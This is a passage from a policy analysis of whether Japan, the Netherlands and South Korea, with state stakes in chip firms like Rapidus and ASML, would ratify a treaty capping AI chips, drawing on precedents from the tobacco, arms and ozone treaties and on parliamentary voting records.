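In October 2025 China blocked exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Dutch-based chipmaker, after the Dutch government had taken control of important company decisions. European carmakers soon ran short of parts, and in November the Dutch suspended their order. Dutch ministers have now experienced Chinese retaliation. They also argue that the bill would speed up China's development of its own machines. A government that believed this would oppose the bill even if it did not care about ASML's profits.

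There are too few cases to isolate one cause. The bill combined a bigger loss, a stronger challenge to sovereignty and more hostile pressure, and it came when the Dutch stake was at its largest. The record may also be biased, because American officials probably asked their allies for limits they expected them to accept, and any demand that an ally quietly refused may never have become public. Separating the effect of cost from that of sovereignty would require a case in which a government could help design an expensive limit, and no such case has yet arisen in export controls.

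### How a treaty would differ from an ally's demand

In June, Sjoerdsma objected to coercion and said that cooperation across borders had to be voluntary. By that reasoning, the Dutch government could accept in a treaty some of the restrictions that it rejects in the MATCH Act. It might help write the treaty, and could bargain for exceptions before signing, such as permission to keep servicing old machines.

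Whether China joined a treaty would matter as much. The bill is aimed at China, so any ally that complies risks Chinese retaliation and helps create demand for Chinese machines. Both problems would be much smaller if China joined. If it stayed out, ratifying the treaty would look more like complying with the bill, and the Dutch government's objections in 2026 would be a better indication of how it would respond.

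A treaty would also need parliament's approval and would be harder to reverse than the Dutch and Japanese controls, which ministers issued and could loosen themselves. The Dutch lower house has now defended ASML against foreign legislation, but it was supporting its own government when it did so. Members might vote differently if the government had negotiated the limits itself and asked them to approve the result.

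Some treaties would also face the sovereignty objection. The MIRI draft would let Washington or Beijing veto each sale of a chipmaking machine, and the two could later rewrite the agreement without a Dutch vote. Sjoerdsma's insistence that such matters are for the Netherlands to decide would apply to the draft almost as well as to the MATCH Act.

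## Treaties that restricted industries governments owned or supported

None of those export controls went to a ratification vote, but three older treaties, on tobacco, arms and ozone-depleting chemicals, did. Each restricted an industry that some of the ratifying governments owned or protected. Governments with large shareholdings joined all three, often early. Their stakes seem to have mattered less to whether they joined than to what the treaties required and how fully governments carried them out, though the last two may have other explanations too.

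### Japan Tobacco and its largest shareholder

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control commits its parties to discourage smoking through taxes, health warnings, limits on advertising and protection from secondhand smoke. It does not ban cigarettes or limit how many a company may sell. The treaty took effect in February 2005 and has 183 parties, according to the United Nations' *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Japan accepted it on 8 June 2004, and acceptance binds a state in the same way as ratification.

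Japan's finance minister is the largest shareholder in Japan Tobacco, one of the world's biggest cigarette companies. The law required the state to keep two-thirds of the shares until 2002. The government cut its holding to 50 percent in 2004, the year it joined the treaty, and later sold more to help pay for recovery from the 2011 earthquake, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Japan Tobacco Group*. The minister still held 666,885,200 shares at the end of 2025 (Japan Tobacco's *Integrated Report 2026* (2026)), just over the legal minimum of one-third of the roughly 2 billion issued. The 224 million shares that the company itself holds carry no votes, so the state has nearly 38 percent of the votes, compared with 11.5 percent at Rapidus.

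Japan used the negotiations to make the treaty less strict. *Health treaty dilution* (Assunta and Chapman, 2006) compared Japan's proposals at six rounds of talks with the first draft and the final text. Japan asked for deletions at least 35 times and used the word "appropriate" at least 34 times, usually to leave a decision to each government. Japan Tobacco had asked for much the same at a public hearing just before the talks.

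| Issue | First draft | Japan's position | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Light" and "mild" on packs | Ban these terms | "Appropriate measures" against misleading use | Ban misleading labels, which may include these terms |
| Pictures in health warnings | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Advertising to adults | Strict restrictions | "Appropriate" restrictions | A comprehensive ban or restrictions |
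| Companies' legal liability | Pass laws on it | Delete | Consider passing laws |
| Funding for poorer countries | A voluntary mechanism | Delete | Promote existing channels "as appropriate" |

Japan's finance ministry sent nobody to the first two rounds of talks, but by the last round it had as many delegates as the health ministry. By then Japan's delegation had grown from 7 people to 20, the largest of any country.

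This doesn't prove that Japan caused the changes. The United States, Germany, China and others also wanted a broad treaty, and negotiators worked by consensus, which favours countries that want the weakest terms. Assunta chaired an alliance of groups campaigning for a strong treaty, so she was not neutral. Japan also lost on advertising. The treaty lets a country restrict advertising instead of banning it only if its constitution rules out a full ban, which is stricter than the first draft.

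It is also unclear whether Japan's shareholding explains its position. Derek Yach, who had run the WHO's tobacco programme, told Assunta that Japan resisted any rule that would force businesses to change, and did the same on food and medicines. The government might have asked for flexible wording even if it had owned no shares. Tobacco taxes also gave it a financial interest, as they bring in around ¥2 trillion a year, many times the dividends on its shares.

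The best evidence about ratification is an interview with Assunta in which a Japanese foreign ministry official defended the treaty's flexible wording. The official said that without it, Japan and many other countries would find it very hard to comply and would "never be able to ratify". By this account, Japan could join because it had first made the treaty easier to comply with. Another official wrote after the treaty's adoption that Japan needed no new laws or spending to comply.

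Public pressure also influenced Japan. Campaigners gave it more "Dirty Ashtray Awards" for its negotiating positions than they gave any other country, and one group put it in an "axis of evil" in 2002. A former health ministry official said this had shocked the delegation. Assunta and Chapman conclude that a weakened text let the government satisfy both its critics and the tobacco industry.

### How Japan has carried out the treaty

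Japan has done less than the treaty's guidelines recommend. Satomura, Iwanaga and colleagues (2008), in *The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) and Japanese anti-tobacco measures*, judged Japan's early efforts insufficient. By 2020 it had still not implemented any of the treaty's main policies at the highest level, according to *Survey Methods of the 2018 International Tobacco Control (ITC) Japan Survey*. Its strongest policy was taxation, but taxes made up 63 percent of the price of cigarettes, below the 70 percent the WHO recommends. The survey paper calls the state's shareholding the likely cause but does not test this.

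A 2018 law in Japan made schools, hospitals and government offices smoke-free indoors, but exempted about 55 percent of existing restaurants and bars, according to *Using human rights measures to advance tobacco control*. Tokyo's city government, which owns no tobacco company, set stricter rules than the national government, which part-owns one. The city's ordinance exempts only restaurants and bars without employees, and covers an estimated 84 percent of those in Tokyo.

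Japan still has no legal ban on tobacco advertising or sponsorship, according to the Global Tobacco Index, which campaigners compile. A 1984 law meant to help the tobacco industry grow and to secure government revenue is also still in force. It requires Japan Tobacco to contract with domestic growers every year, so farmers have an interest in the law too.

Smoking has nevertheless fallen a lot in Japan since 2004. Higher tobacco taxes probably helped, and the finance ministry had a reason to accept them because it collects the revenue. Many smokers have also switched to heated tobacco, which Japan Tobacco sells too.

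### China, Switzerland and others

Other countries' decisions on the tobacco treaty do not consistently match whether their governments owned tobacco companies. The ratification dates below come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*.

| Country | Stake in tobacco | Joined the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Half of Japan Tobacco in 2004 | June 2004 |
| Thailand | A state-owned cigarette maker | November 2004 |
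| China | A state monopoly | October 2005 |
| Malawi | Tobacco is the largest export | August 2023 |
| Cuba | A largely state-owned industry | Signed in 2004, not ratified |
| Switzerland | Taxes and jobs from multinationals | Signed in 2004, not ratified |
| United States | Taxes and jobs from private firms and farms | Signed in 2004, not ratified |

China's state monopoly sells about 97 percent of the country's cigarettes. In 2024 the monopoly brought the government around 1.6 trillion yuan (about $220 billion) in taxes and profits, so China had far more to lose than Japan. China still ratified the treaty. It also formally promised to ban cigarette vending machines, which had almost no effect on sales because Chinese smokers buy from shops.

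China has been weak in implementing the treaty's more costly measures. As of 2025, cigarette packs in mainland China carried no picture warnings, and the country had no national law against smoking in all indoor public places, though several large cities have strict bans. China did restrict tobacco advertising in 2015. Until 2018, the ministry that oversaw the tobacco monopoly also led the government's work on the treaty. China makes about 2.4 trillion cigarettes a year, up from just under 2 trillion when it ratified the treaty.

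The Swiss government owns no shares in the tobacco companies that have their main offices in Switzerland. These companies include Philip Morris International, which has its operations centre in Lausanne, and Japan Tobacco, which has the headquarters of its international business in Geneva. Switzerland signed the treaty in June 2004 but had not ratified it by August 2026. Japan, whose government is Japan Tobacco's largest shareholder, joined the treaty in 2004.

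Part of the reason is that Switzerland normally brings its laws into line with a treaty before ratifying it, and its parliament has long resisted the limits on advertising that this one requires. Japan ratified without an advertising ban and never adopted one. A country that has not ratified can therefore be taking the obligations more seriously than one that has.

Cuba shows that a government that owns its tobacco industry may also stay out of the treaty. Malawi's case suggests that depending on an industry can delay a decision on joining for years, even where private growers produce the crop. Thailand is the best counterexample to the idea that state ownership weakens enforcement. It has large picture warnings and in 2019 became the first country in Asia to require plain packaging, although its government owns the main domestic cigarette maker. This fits the objection that a state can restrain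 its own firm more easily than a private one.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty took effect in December 2014. It prohibits a government from allowing an export if it knows the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases, the government must assess the risk of serious violations and refuse the export if that risk is "overriding". The treaty doesn't limit quantity, and each exporting government makes its own assessment. The treaty has 118 parties and another 25 signatories, according to *Status of Participation* (Solmirano, 2026).

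| Country | State ownership of arms makers | Joined the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| France | Most of Naval Group, about a quarter of Thales, smaller shares of Airbus and Safran | April 2014 |
| Italy | About 30 percent of Leonardo, most of the shipbuilder Fincantieri | April 2014 |
| Japan | Almost none | May 2014 |
| Netherlands | Almost none | December 2014 |
| South Korea | About a quarter of Korea Aerospace Industries, through a state bank | November 2016 |
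| China | Nearly the whole industry | July 2020 |
| United States | None | Signed in 2013, rejected in 2019 |
| Russia | Most of the industry | Never signed |

France and Italy, which own large parts of their arms industries, joined the Arms Trade Treaty before the Netherlands and Japan, which own almost none of theirs. France and Italy gave up little, because a binding European Union policy from 2008 already required similar checks. Japan gave up even less, because it had banned nearly all arms exports for decades and relaxed the ban only a month before it joined. Japan was also one of seven countries that proposed the first UN resolution on such a treaty in 2006, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Arms Trade Treaty*.

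South Korea ratified the treaty three and a half years after signing it. Its arms exports were growing quickly at the time, which fits the argument about stakes, but no South Korean official seems to have given that growth as the reason for the delay.

Total sales did not visibly fall. France exported 47 percent more major weapons in 2019–23 than in 2014–18, Italy 86 percent more and South Korea 12 percent more. The United States, which rejected the treaty, exported 17 percent more. War and rising military budgets probably explain most of these changes, so the figures can't show whether the treaty stopped particular sales.

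In 2021 Italy cancelled licences for a German-owned factory in Sardinia to sell bombs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Months earlier it had let state-controlled Fincantieri sell two frigates to Egypt despite protests over human rights. Italy's financial interest in Fincantieri could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that Saudi Arabia had used bombs from the Sardinian factory in Yemen, while there was no similar evidence against the frigates.

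Courts can also interpret flexible wording more strictly. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court relied partly on the treaty when it ordered the government to stop sending parts for F-35 fighter jets to Israel. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that the government itself should reassess the licence. If a Dutch minister agreed to a vague limit on chipmaking machines, courts might also have a say in what it meant.

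### How chemical companies came to support the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the closest of the three to a cap on AI chips, because it limited production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics, but they depleted the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Under the original timetable, industrial countries had to hold CFC production at its 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level by July 1993 and 50 percent by July 1998 (McDonald, 1989, *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*).

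The largest producer was the American company DuPont, with nearly a quarter of world capacity. It opposed limits for more than a decade and then changed its mind. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute the change largely to DuPont's commercial interests:

1. In the 1970s American consumers and regulators turned against CFC aerosols. The lost sales left DuPont with too much capacity and low profits on CFCs.
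2. By the late 1970s its scientists had identified several substitutes. Customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were available, so in the early 1980s DuPont stopped funding the research.
3. In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. DuPont soon expected strict American rules that would not bind its foreign competitors.
4. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international limit. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, but only if governments restricted the old product.

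DuPont therefore had candidate substitutes when it changed sides, but none ready to sell. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that in 1989 the company expected to start commercial production of a leading substitute by the end of 1990. The treaty helped create the market that made this investment worthwhile.

The French state controlled the oil company Elf Aquitaine until 1994, according to *Elf Aquitaine SA*, and Elf wholly owned the chemical company Atochem, according to Atochem (1988). In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government acknowledged that Atochem was the world's second-largest CFC producer. Falkner writes that Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

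France still ratified the treaty in December 1988. In its answer, the government explained that savings and recycling would make the first 20 percent cut fairly easy, but that the 50 percent cut would require substitutes. Atochem was by then competing to develop them. In March 1989, France and the other members of the European Community agreed to go beyond the treaty and stop using the main CFCs by the end of the century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer*.

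This is the only one of the three treaties in which a state owner accepted a binding cut in its own firm's output. State ownership doesn't seem to have made France unusually stubborn, since Britain, whose producer ICI was private, also resisted strict limits before 1987.

The protocol also let countries add the output of factories already under construction to their 1986 production, if national legislation had provided for the factories before 1987 and they were finished by the end of 1990. This suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new plants. Japan could ask for similar treatment in an AI treaty for Rapidus and TSMC's second Kumamoto factory.

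The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it. Japan and the Netherlands joined in 1988, but South Korea waited until February 1992. By then it risked losing export markets for refrigerators and other goods that contained or depended on CFCs. This risk was probably at least part of why South Korea joined, which suggests that a ban on sales to non-parties can lead a reluctant exporter to join a treaty.

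The treaty, strengthened several times since, has ended 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

### Why chipmakers may not have a substitute

A substitute for AI chips would be much harder to find than a substitute for CFCs, which had to cool a refrigerator without harming the ozone layer. The proposed treaty is meant to limit the same computing power that customers pay for, so a different chip that trained AI models just as well would fall under the same cap.

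CFCs made up about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue and earned it little profit, whereas high-bandwidth memory was around 30 percent of SK hynix's revenue at the end of 2024 and is among its most profitable products. CFCs were also a tiny part of a refrigerator's price, so manufacturers could afford expensive replacements. Processors, however, are the largest cost of an AI data centre, so the companies that buy them would resist a treaty that made them scarce or more expensive.

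Memory makers could go back to making ordinary memory and foundries to making phone chips, but these products already have suppliers. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which created a profitable new market for CFC substitutes, an AI treaty would not create a new market for these firms.

The nearest equivalent might be an AI chip that could verify its location or report how it was being used. If a treaty allowed only such chips in large data centres, owners might have to replace millions of older ones. Nvidia, TSMC and SK hynix could then gain from ratification, and so could ASML if chipmakers needed more machines to meet the demand. These companies could gain only if the treaty regulated how people used AI chips and still allowed large numbers of them, because a tight cap would leave few replacements to sell.

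DuPont's experience also shows that a new market can disappoint. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them altogether, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress later taxed the company's windfall profits from CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

### Weaken the treaty or refuse it

State ownership does not predict refusal to join in these cases. Japan, China, France and Italy joined treaties that restricted their own firms, while the United States stayed out of two of these treaties although it did not own the companies concerned. Ownership does not guarantee consent either, as the cases of Cuba and Russia show.

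There is better evidence that governments with a stake in an industry weaken treaties that restrict it, both during negotiations and after ratification. Japan weakened the tobacco treaty at both stages, and China has implemented it selectively. But Thailand enforced it strictly despite its stake, and governments without shares, such as Germany's, also argued for weaker wording. A stake probably makes a government more likely to weaken a treaty, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

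An AI treaty might leave less room for this. Negotiators can replace a ban on "light" cigarettes with "appropriate measures", but a limit of 16 H100 processors leaves no room for such vague wording. Governments could still ask for a higher cap, an exception for servicing or extra time for new factories. The tobacco treaty leaves enforcement to each country, but the MIRI draft would not. A government that could not weaken the text or its enforcement would have to accept the treaty's full effect on its industry or refuse to join. If the Japanese foreign ministry official was right about the tobacco treaty, refusal would be much more likely.

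These comparisons have serious limits. Three treaties are too few to separate the effect of government ownership from the effects of taxes, jobs, public opinion and diplomatic habit. All three were also concluded, so the sample leaves out any treaty that collapsed because an industry's protectors would not negotiate. The tobacco and arms treaties mostly left sales legal. The Montreal Protocol cut production, but of a product with low profits and likely substitutes. None of the three required a government to accept a binding limit on a highly profitable industry that had nothing comparable to sell instead, as a cap on AI chips would require of South Korea.

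## How the stake would bear on a parliamentary vote

A parliament can vote on an AI agreement only after the government has signed it and asked for approval. Ministers who dislike the terms can refuse to sign, or sign and then delay asking for approval, as Switzerland has done with the tobacco treaty since 2004. A stake in a chip firm could give ministers a reason to do either, and so prevent ratification before parliament votes.

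### Ministries with two jobs

| | Supports chip firms | Licenses exports | Would negotiate a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Industry ministry (METI) | METI | Foreign ministry |
| Netherlands | Economics ministry | Foreign ministry | Foreign ministry |
| South Korea | Finance and industry ministries | Industry ministry | Foreign ministry, or the industry ministry for a trade agreement |

METI has the sharpest conflict of duties. It approves Rapidus's plan and budget every year, and for fiscal 2026 it approved ¥514.1 billion for research on making chips and ¥117.4 billion for research on packaging them. It also set the terms of the state's shareholding, and it licenses exports of chipmaking machines. The foreign ministry would negotiate an AI agreement, but it would need METI's specialists to tell it which machines to list and what a limit would cost. If METI said that a cap would ruin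 Rapidus, other ministries could not easily check whether this was true.

By custom the Japanese cabinet decides unanimously, so the industry minister could in principle hold up a treaty. A determined prime minister can dismiss a minister who holds out, as Junichiro Koizumi did in 2005 when his agriculture minister would not agree to dissolve the lower house. METI also does not control AI policy alone. A 2025 law assigns AI planning to a headquarters that is led by the prime minister and includes the whole cabinet, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). But Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi is also counting on Rapidus, and might not want to overrule METI for the sake of a treaty.

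In the Netherlands, one ministry supports the chip industry and another handles export licences. The economics ministry runs Project Beethoven and wants to do more for the industry. In its 2025 letter to parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2025), it points out that Beethoven pays for the conditions for growth, not for innovation itself. The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, who works in the foreign ministry, is responsible for export licences.

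Despite this separation, no minister argues for limits on ASML. Sjoerdsma promised that the cabinet would do everything it could to stop the MATCH Act, Nieuws.nl reported. The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, also opposes it. The two belong to different parties, and neither is in charge of Beethoven. A treaty that Dutch diplomats helped write might divide the ministries more than this foreign bill has.

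In South Korea, the president can settle such disputes. *Korean chips act aims to extend tax cuts for local chipmakers* (Jo, 2023) reports that parliament approved an 8 percent tax credit for large chipmakers in December 2022, although the industry had hoped for about 20 percent. President Yoon Suk Yeol then told the finance ministry to find a larger one. On the day the National Assembly approved the larger credit, trade minister Ahn Duk-geun told the US trade representative that Korean chipmakers were worried about American rules restricting their factories in China.

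The finance ministry had a reason to resist the chipmakers in 2022, because a tax credit costs it revenue. But it would probably side with them against an AI treaty, because it now expects so much tax from them.

### What legislators have voted for

| Vote | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, March 2023 | Raise large firms' credit from 8 to 15 percent | 179 for, 13 against, 39 abstentions |
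| South Korea, February 2025 | Raise it from 15 to 20 percent | 239 for, 14 against, 4 abstentions |
| Japan, April 2025 | Let the state buy shares in Rapidus | Passed, with the main opposition party in favour |
| Japan, April 2026 | Adopt the national budget, including money for Rapidus | Passed, with most opposition parties against |
| Netherlands, October 2023 | Raise the option of EU retaliation for US limits on ASML | Rejected |
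| Netherlands, November 2026 | Ask Congress not to pass the MATCH Act in its present form | Passed, with nearly all parties in favour |

Support for the credits in South Korea's National Assembly grew from 77 percent of the members present in 2023 to 93 percent in 2025. Both main parties backed the 2023 increase, according to Asia Business Daily's *K-Chips Act Passed in National Assembly Plenary Session*, but 39 members abstained. Asia Business Daily's *KCCI "Welcome the Passage of the K-Chips Act"* gives the 2025 count. South Koreans elected a new Assembly between the two votes, in April 2024.

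The Japanese Diet approves chip money every year, usually as a small part of a much larger budget. The fund for chip factories, which pays for TSMC's plants in Kumamoto, received ¥617 billion, ¥450 billion, ¥632.2 billion and ¥471.4 billion in the extra budgets for fiscal 2021 to 2024, according to METI. The state needed a new law to buy shares in Rapidus, and the upper house passed one in 2025. *Japan passes law to buy into Rapidus, boosting control over chip strategy* (Chiang and Li) describes the law as part of a broader push to strengthen the industry. The law also provides for new government bonds to finance support for chips and AI, according to an official outline on Japanese Law Translation.

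The Constitutional Democratic Party (CDP), then the largest opposition party, voted for that law with some misgivings. Its members had visited the Rapidus factory that February. According to the party's *国会レポート2025* (2025), some of them worried about spending so much tax money when the company's sales plans were partly secret and private funding was uncertain. The CDP asked for an amendment requiring progress reports to the Diet about every three months, but settled for a non-binding resolution.

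Kwon (2026), in *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*, explains that Rapidus wants to borrow about ¥2 trillion from banks, which will lend only once it has enough capital of its own. If the Diet rejected the ¥150 billion that METI wants to invest in fiscal 2027, it could therefore put some of those loans at risk as well.

According to Computable, the Dutch caretaker cabinet took much of Beethoven's money from the National Growth Fund, which it had frozen earlier the same month. Parties of the right and left have since supported the chip industry. *Motie van het lid Martens-America c.s.* (Martens-America, 2024), a motion from October 2024, credited Beethoven with improving the business climate around Eindhoven and the industry with strengthening the country's geopolitical position. According to Eerste Kamer records, Joris Thijssen of the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA said in a debate that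 it was unacceptable that nobody could be certain ASML would get a nature permit for its expansion. He had just argued against unequal treatment of Dutch and foreign skilled workers, and ASML had lobbied for the opposite position.

The anti-immigration PVV is the main exception. It opposed both chip industry motions listed in Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Halfgeleiderindustrie* (2025), including one on agreements with the provinces about chip clusters. Its spokesman was also the only one in the November 2026 debate not to sign the motion against the MATCH Act.

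The two Dutch votes on ASML's exports come closest to a choice between a firm's sales and a foreign policy aim. In October 2023 the pro-European party Volt proposed considering the use of the EU's anti-coercion instrument, which lets the Union retaliate against countries that use trade to force a policy change. Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Europese top van 26 en 27 oktober 2023* (2023) records eight groups in favour, mostly on the left, and eleven against. Six of the parties that voted against (D66, VVD, CDA, ChristenUnie, SGP and JA21) signed the second motion three years later.

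Threatening to retaliate is a much bigger step than asking Congress to reconsider, so they had not simply changed their minds. The 2026 motion also accepted the American security concerns and described Dutch export policy as very strict. According to Nieuws.nl, a committee then wrote to Congress, complaining that the bill replaced partnership with coercion. So the house was both defending ASML and objecting to Washington's conduct, and the vote does not show how much each mattered.

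### Why these votes predict little

A tax credit helps a popular industry and spreads the cost over all taxpayers, whereas an AI treaty would hurt that industry in exchange for a lower risk of disaster. A legislator could easily support both. One who voted for the K-Chips Act because chips matter to national security might also vote for a treaty on national security grounds, if the danger from AI seemed large enough.

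Budget votes are even less informative, because members can only accept or reject the whole budget. In December 2024 the CDP voted against an extra budget that contained the ¥471.4 billion for chip factories. Its objections included the budget's size and gaps in the earthquake relief. Four months later it voted for the Rapidus law. Japan Press Weekly's *FY2026 budget funding military buildup with tax hikes* (2026) lists the CDP, the Communists, Komeito and two other parties as opponents of the fiscal 2026 budget. The publication supports the Communist Party, and its complaints about the budget concern military spending and welfare cuts.

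These votes do show that few members of the three parliaments oppose the chip industry. A party that wanted to protect chip firms by rejecting a treaty could cite this existing support, including the 239 votes in South Korea.

Votes on trade treaties are a better guide to how narrow a majority can be. The EU's trade agreement with Canada threatened no Dutch firm as large as ASML, yet the Dutch lower house approved it by only 72 to 69 in 2020, more than three years after the EU signed it. The senate did not approve it until 2022, by 40 to 35.

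### Members from chip regions

The Dutch elect all 150 members of the lower house from national party lists, so no member represents Eindhoven alone. The region has to seek influence through the parties, or through its mayor and ASML's meetings with ministers. In Japan, Chitose and the area around TSMC's factories each lie in a single-seat district of the lower house. The members for those districts would have a strong reason to oppose a treaty that stopped a factory, but they hold only two of the 465 seats.

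South Korea is different because Gyeonggi, the province surrounding Seoul, elects 60 of the Assembly's 300 members and contains Samsung's largest chip plants and SK hynix's headquarters. Both firms are also building in the Gyeonggi city of Yongin, where Jo puts the planned investments at 300 trillion won for Samsung, by 2042, and 120 trillion won for SK hynix. Many Gyeonggi districts have no chip plant, but no party could win a national majority while ignoring the province.

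Party discipline limits what local members can do. Dutch parties usually vote as blocs, and the house records most votes by party. The Jetten cabinet's three parties won only 66 seats in 2025, so the cabinet would need opposition votes to approve a treaty. It would have to bargain for them with opposition leaders instead of with members from Brabant.

Japanese parties are also strict about how their members vote. In July 2026 the upper house passed a bill on a secondary capital by 123 votes to 121, with the coalition mainly on one side and the large opposition parties on the other (Jiji Press, *Japan's Diet Enacts Secondary Capital Bill after Showdown*, 2026). That spring the coalition was four seats short of a majority in the upper house and needed a small party and independents to pass the budget (Jiji Press, *Japan Diet Passes FY 2026 Govt Budget*, 2026).

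Japan's upper house is closely divided, but the lower house can approve a treaty without it. The upper house could still block the laws needed to carry the treaty out, such as one that let foreign inspectors into Rapidus, unless two-thirds of the lower house voted to override it.

Members of the same South Korean party usually vote together on important matters. President Lee Jae-myung's party has a majority in the Assembly, so a treaty that Lee signed and wanted ratified would probably pass before the next election in 2028. In all three countries, a stake would affect the outcome mostly through ministers and party leaders. A revolt by members from chip regions would matter where the majority was thin.

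### Reasons to ratify

Among the three countries, public concern about AI seems weakest in South Korea, where the financial stake is largest. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, only 16 percent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Half of Americans were, and Japan and the Netherlands fell in between. In another 2025 survey, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70 percent of respondents across 47 countries, including these three, thought that AI needed regulation.

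Neither survey asked about limiting chips, and a person can want rules on deepfakes without wanting to close a memory plant. Both also predate the AI breakthroughs and security incidents of 2026. A serious accident could change opinion within weeks, and legislators who had never thought about the subject would have to explain their votes.

None of the three governments seems to have endorsed limiting AI chips for the sake of safety. All three signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but the declaration is not binding. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts safety duties on developers of the largest models, and EU law does the same in the Netherlands. Neither law limits how much computing power a company may own.

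Japan has mostly tried to speed AI up. In April 2025 the lower house's cabinet committee passed a resolution asking the government to promote research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI act in line with human values and intentions, and to weigh the benefits of adopting AI rather than only minimise the risks. In July 2026 the Diet made it easier to use personal data for developing AI, with votes from the coalition and two opposition parties, while tightening safeguards against misuse (Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development*). A parliament that worries about falling behind in AI may be reluctant to approve a treaty even if the state owns no shares in a chip firm.

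Pressure from the United States could have the opposite effect. Tens of thousands of American troops are stationed in Japan and South Korea, and both governments have usually sought a compromise with Washington on chip exports. If the United States had founded the treaty, as in the MIRI draft, their dependence on American protection would favour ratification. The Dutch rely on NATO, but their campaign against the MATCH Act shows that this does not guarantee agreement with Washington. If a treaty came from Europe or the United Nations and Washington opposed it, alliance pressure would be a reason to stay out.

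The fear of being shut out of trade might be stronger still, and the state's stake in Rapidus would be a reason to join. According to METI's summary, Rapidus developed its 2-nanometre process with IBM in Albany, New York, works with the Belgian research centre imec and ordered its EUV equipment from abroad. If the other countries joined the treaty and Japan did not, a ban on sales to non-parties could leave Rapidus without new machines, and the state would then lose its investment. METI would probably be the first to object to the treaty, but this risk might make it the ministry most anxious to join.

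South Korean memory makers would be in a similar position, and a similar risk helped bring South Korea into the ozone treaty. But fear of exclusion leads governments to join only if enough important suppliers and customers have already joined. Each of the three governments could wait for the others, and while they all waited, none would lose anything by staying out.

### Terms that could offset the loss

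The argument's fourth premise is that nothing would offset the loss. Five terms might help negotiators offset it, though some would defeat the purpose of the agreement.

| Term | Government it would help most | Effect on the agreement's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Trade reserved for parties | The Netherlands, if China joins | Helps, by keeping chips and machines from outsiders |
| Compensation | Japan, because its loss is the smallest to cover | Depends on whether it pays firms to close AI production or keep it ready |
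| Phased limits | South Korea | Weakens it, because the stock of AI chips keeps growing |
| Continued servicing | The Netherlands | Keeps factories running, but gives parties a way to punish cheating |
| Output quotas | South Korea, and Japan if newcomers get a share | Harmless only if the total stays fixed |

Reserving trade for parties has no downside for the agreement, and the MIRI draft already does it. The Dutch would gain from it only if China joined. Under a tight cap, no one would gain much, because members of the protected market would be allowed to buy very few AI chips.

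The most direct way to offset losses from a treaty is with money. In 2011 the South Korean Assembly approved a trade agreement with the United States by 151 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions and most of the opposition absent. The government had promised farmers more than 20 trillion won in support over about a decade. An AI cap might cause much larger losses than farmers faced. If it cut the profit expected for Samsung and SK hynix in 2026 by a tenth, making up the difference would cost almost 64 trillion won, or $47 billion, every year. Other countries would be very unlikely to pay that much to two of the world's richest companies.

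Compensating Japan would cost much less. It would take a single payment of ¥250 billion, about $1.6 billion, to repay what the state had spent on Rapidus shares by June 2026. That would not make up for losing the hope of a domestic chip supply, which ministers mostly talk about. In the Netherlands, other countries would do better to support towns and suppliers than to pay ASML, because EU rules restrict direct aid to companies and voters might resent it.

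Paying a memory maker for every AI production line it leaves idle also gives it a reason to keep those lines in working order, and a state that left the agreement could then restart them. Paying firms to convert or dismantle the lines avoids this, but it costs more and makes the loss permanent, which is what a reluctant parliament fears.

Phasing in the limits would suit South Korea because its firms have just bought a lot of equipment. With a few years' notice, they could earn back some of the cost and use their tax credits, and the government could draw on its new Future Fund while revenue fell. Japan's Rapidus would benefit less, since it plans to start mass production only in fiscal 2027 and the stricter limits might take effect just as it gained customers.

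The delay would considerably reduce safety. If the world's stock of AI chips equals two years of production, and the treaty allows three more years at the present rate before cutting output, the stock would grow to two and a half times its present size, assuming no chips wore out. Monitoring could reduce the danger, but there would be far more computing power to monitor by the time the cuts began. People who expect superintelligence within a few years would probably think such a treaty pointless.

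Servicing matters most to ASML, which should earn almost €13 billion from servicing and upgrading machines in 2026. A clause allowing maintenance in all countries that are party to the treaty would protect most of the servicing income even if a cap cut orders for new machines. It would also give Dutch ministers a clear concession to show parliament, whose motion on the MATCH Act specifically mentioned the bill's ban on maintenance.

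Servicing would undermine the agreement if China stayed out, because ASML's engineers would be helping Chinese factories make the chips that everyone else had agreed to limit. If China joined, the parties could stop maintenance at any factory that broke the rules, and its output would fall over the following months. Banning servicing from the start would remove that threat. Stopping maintenance would work slowly, though, and would have little effect on a country that had stockpiled parts or trained its own technicians.

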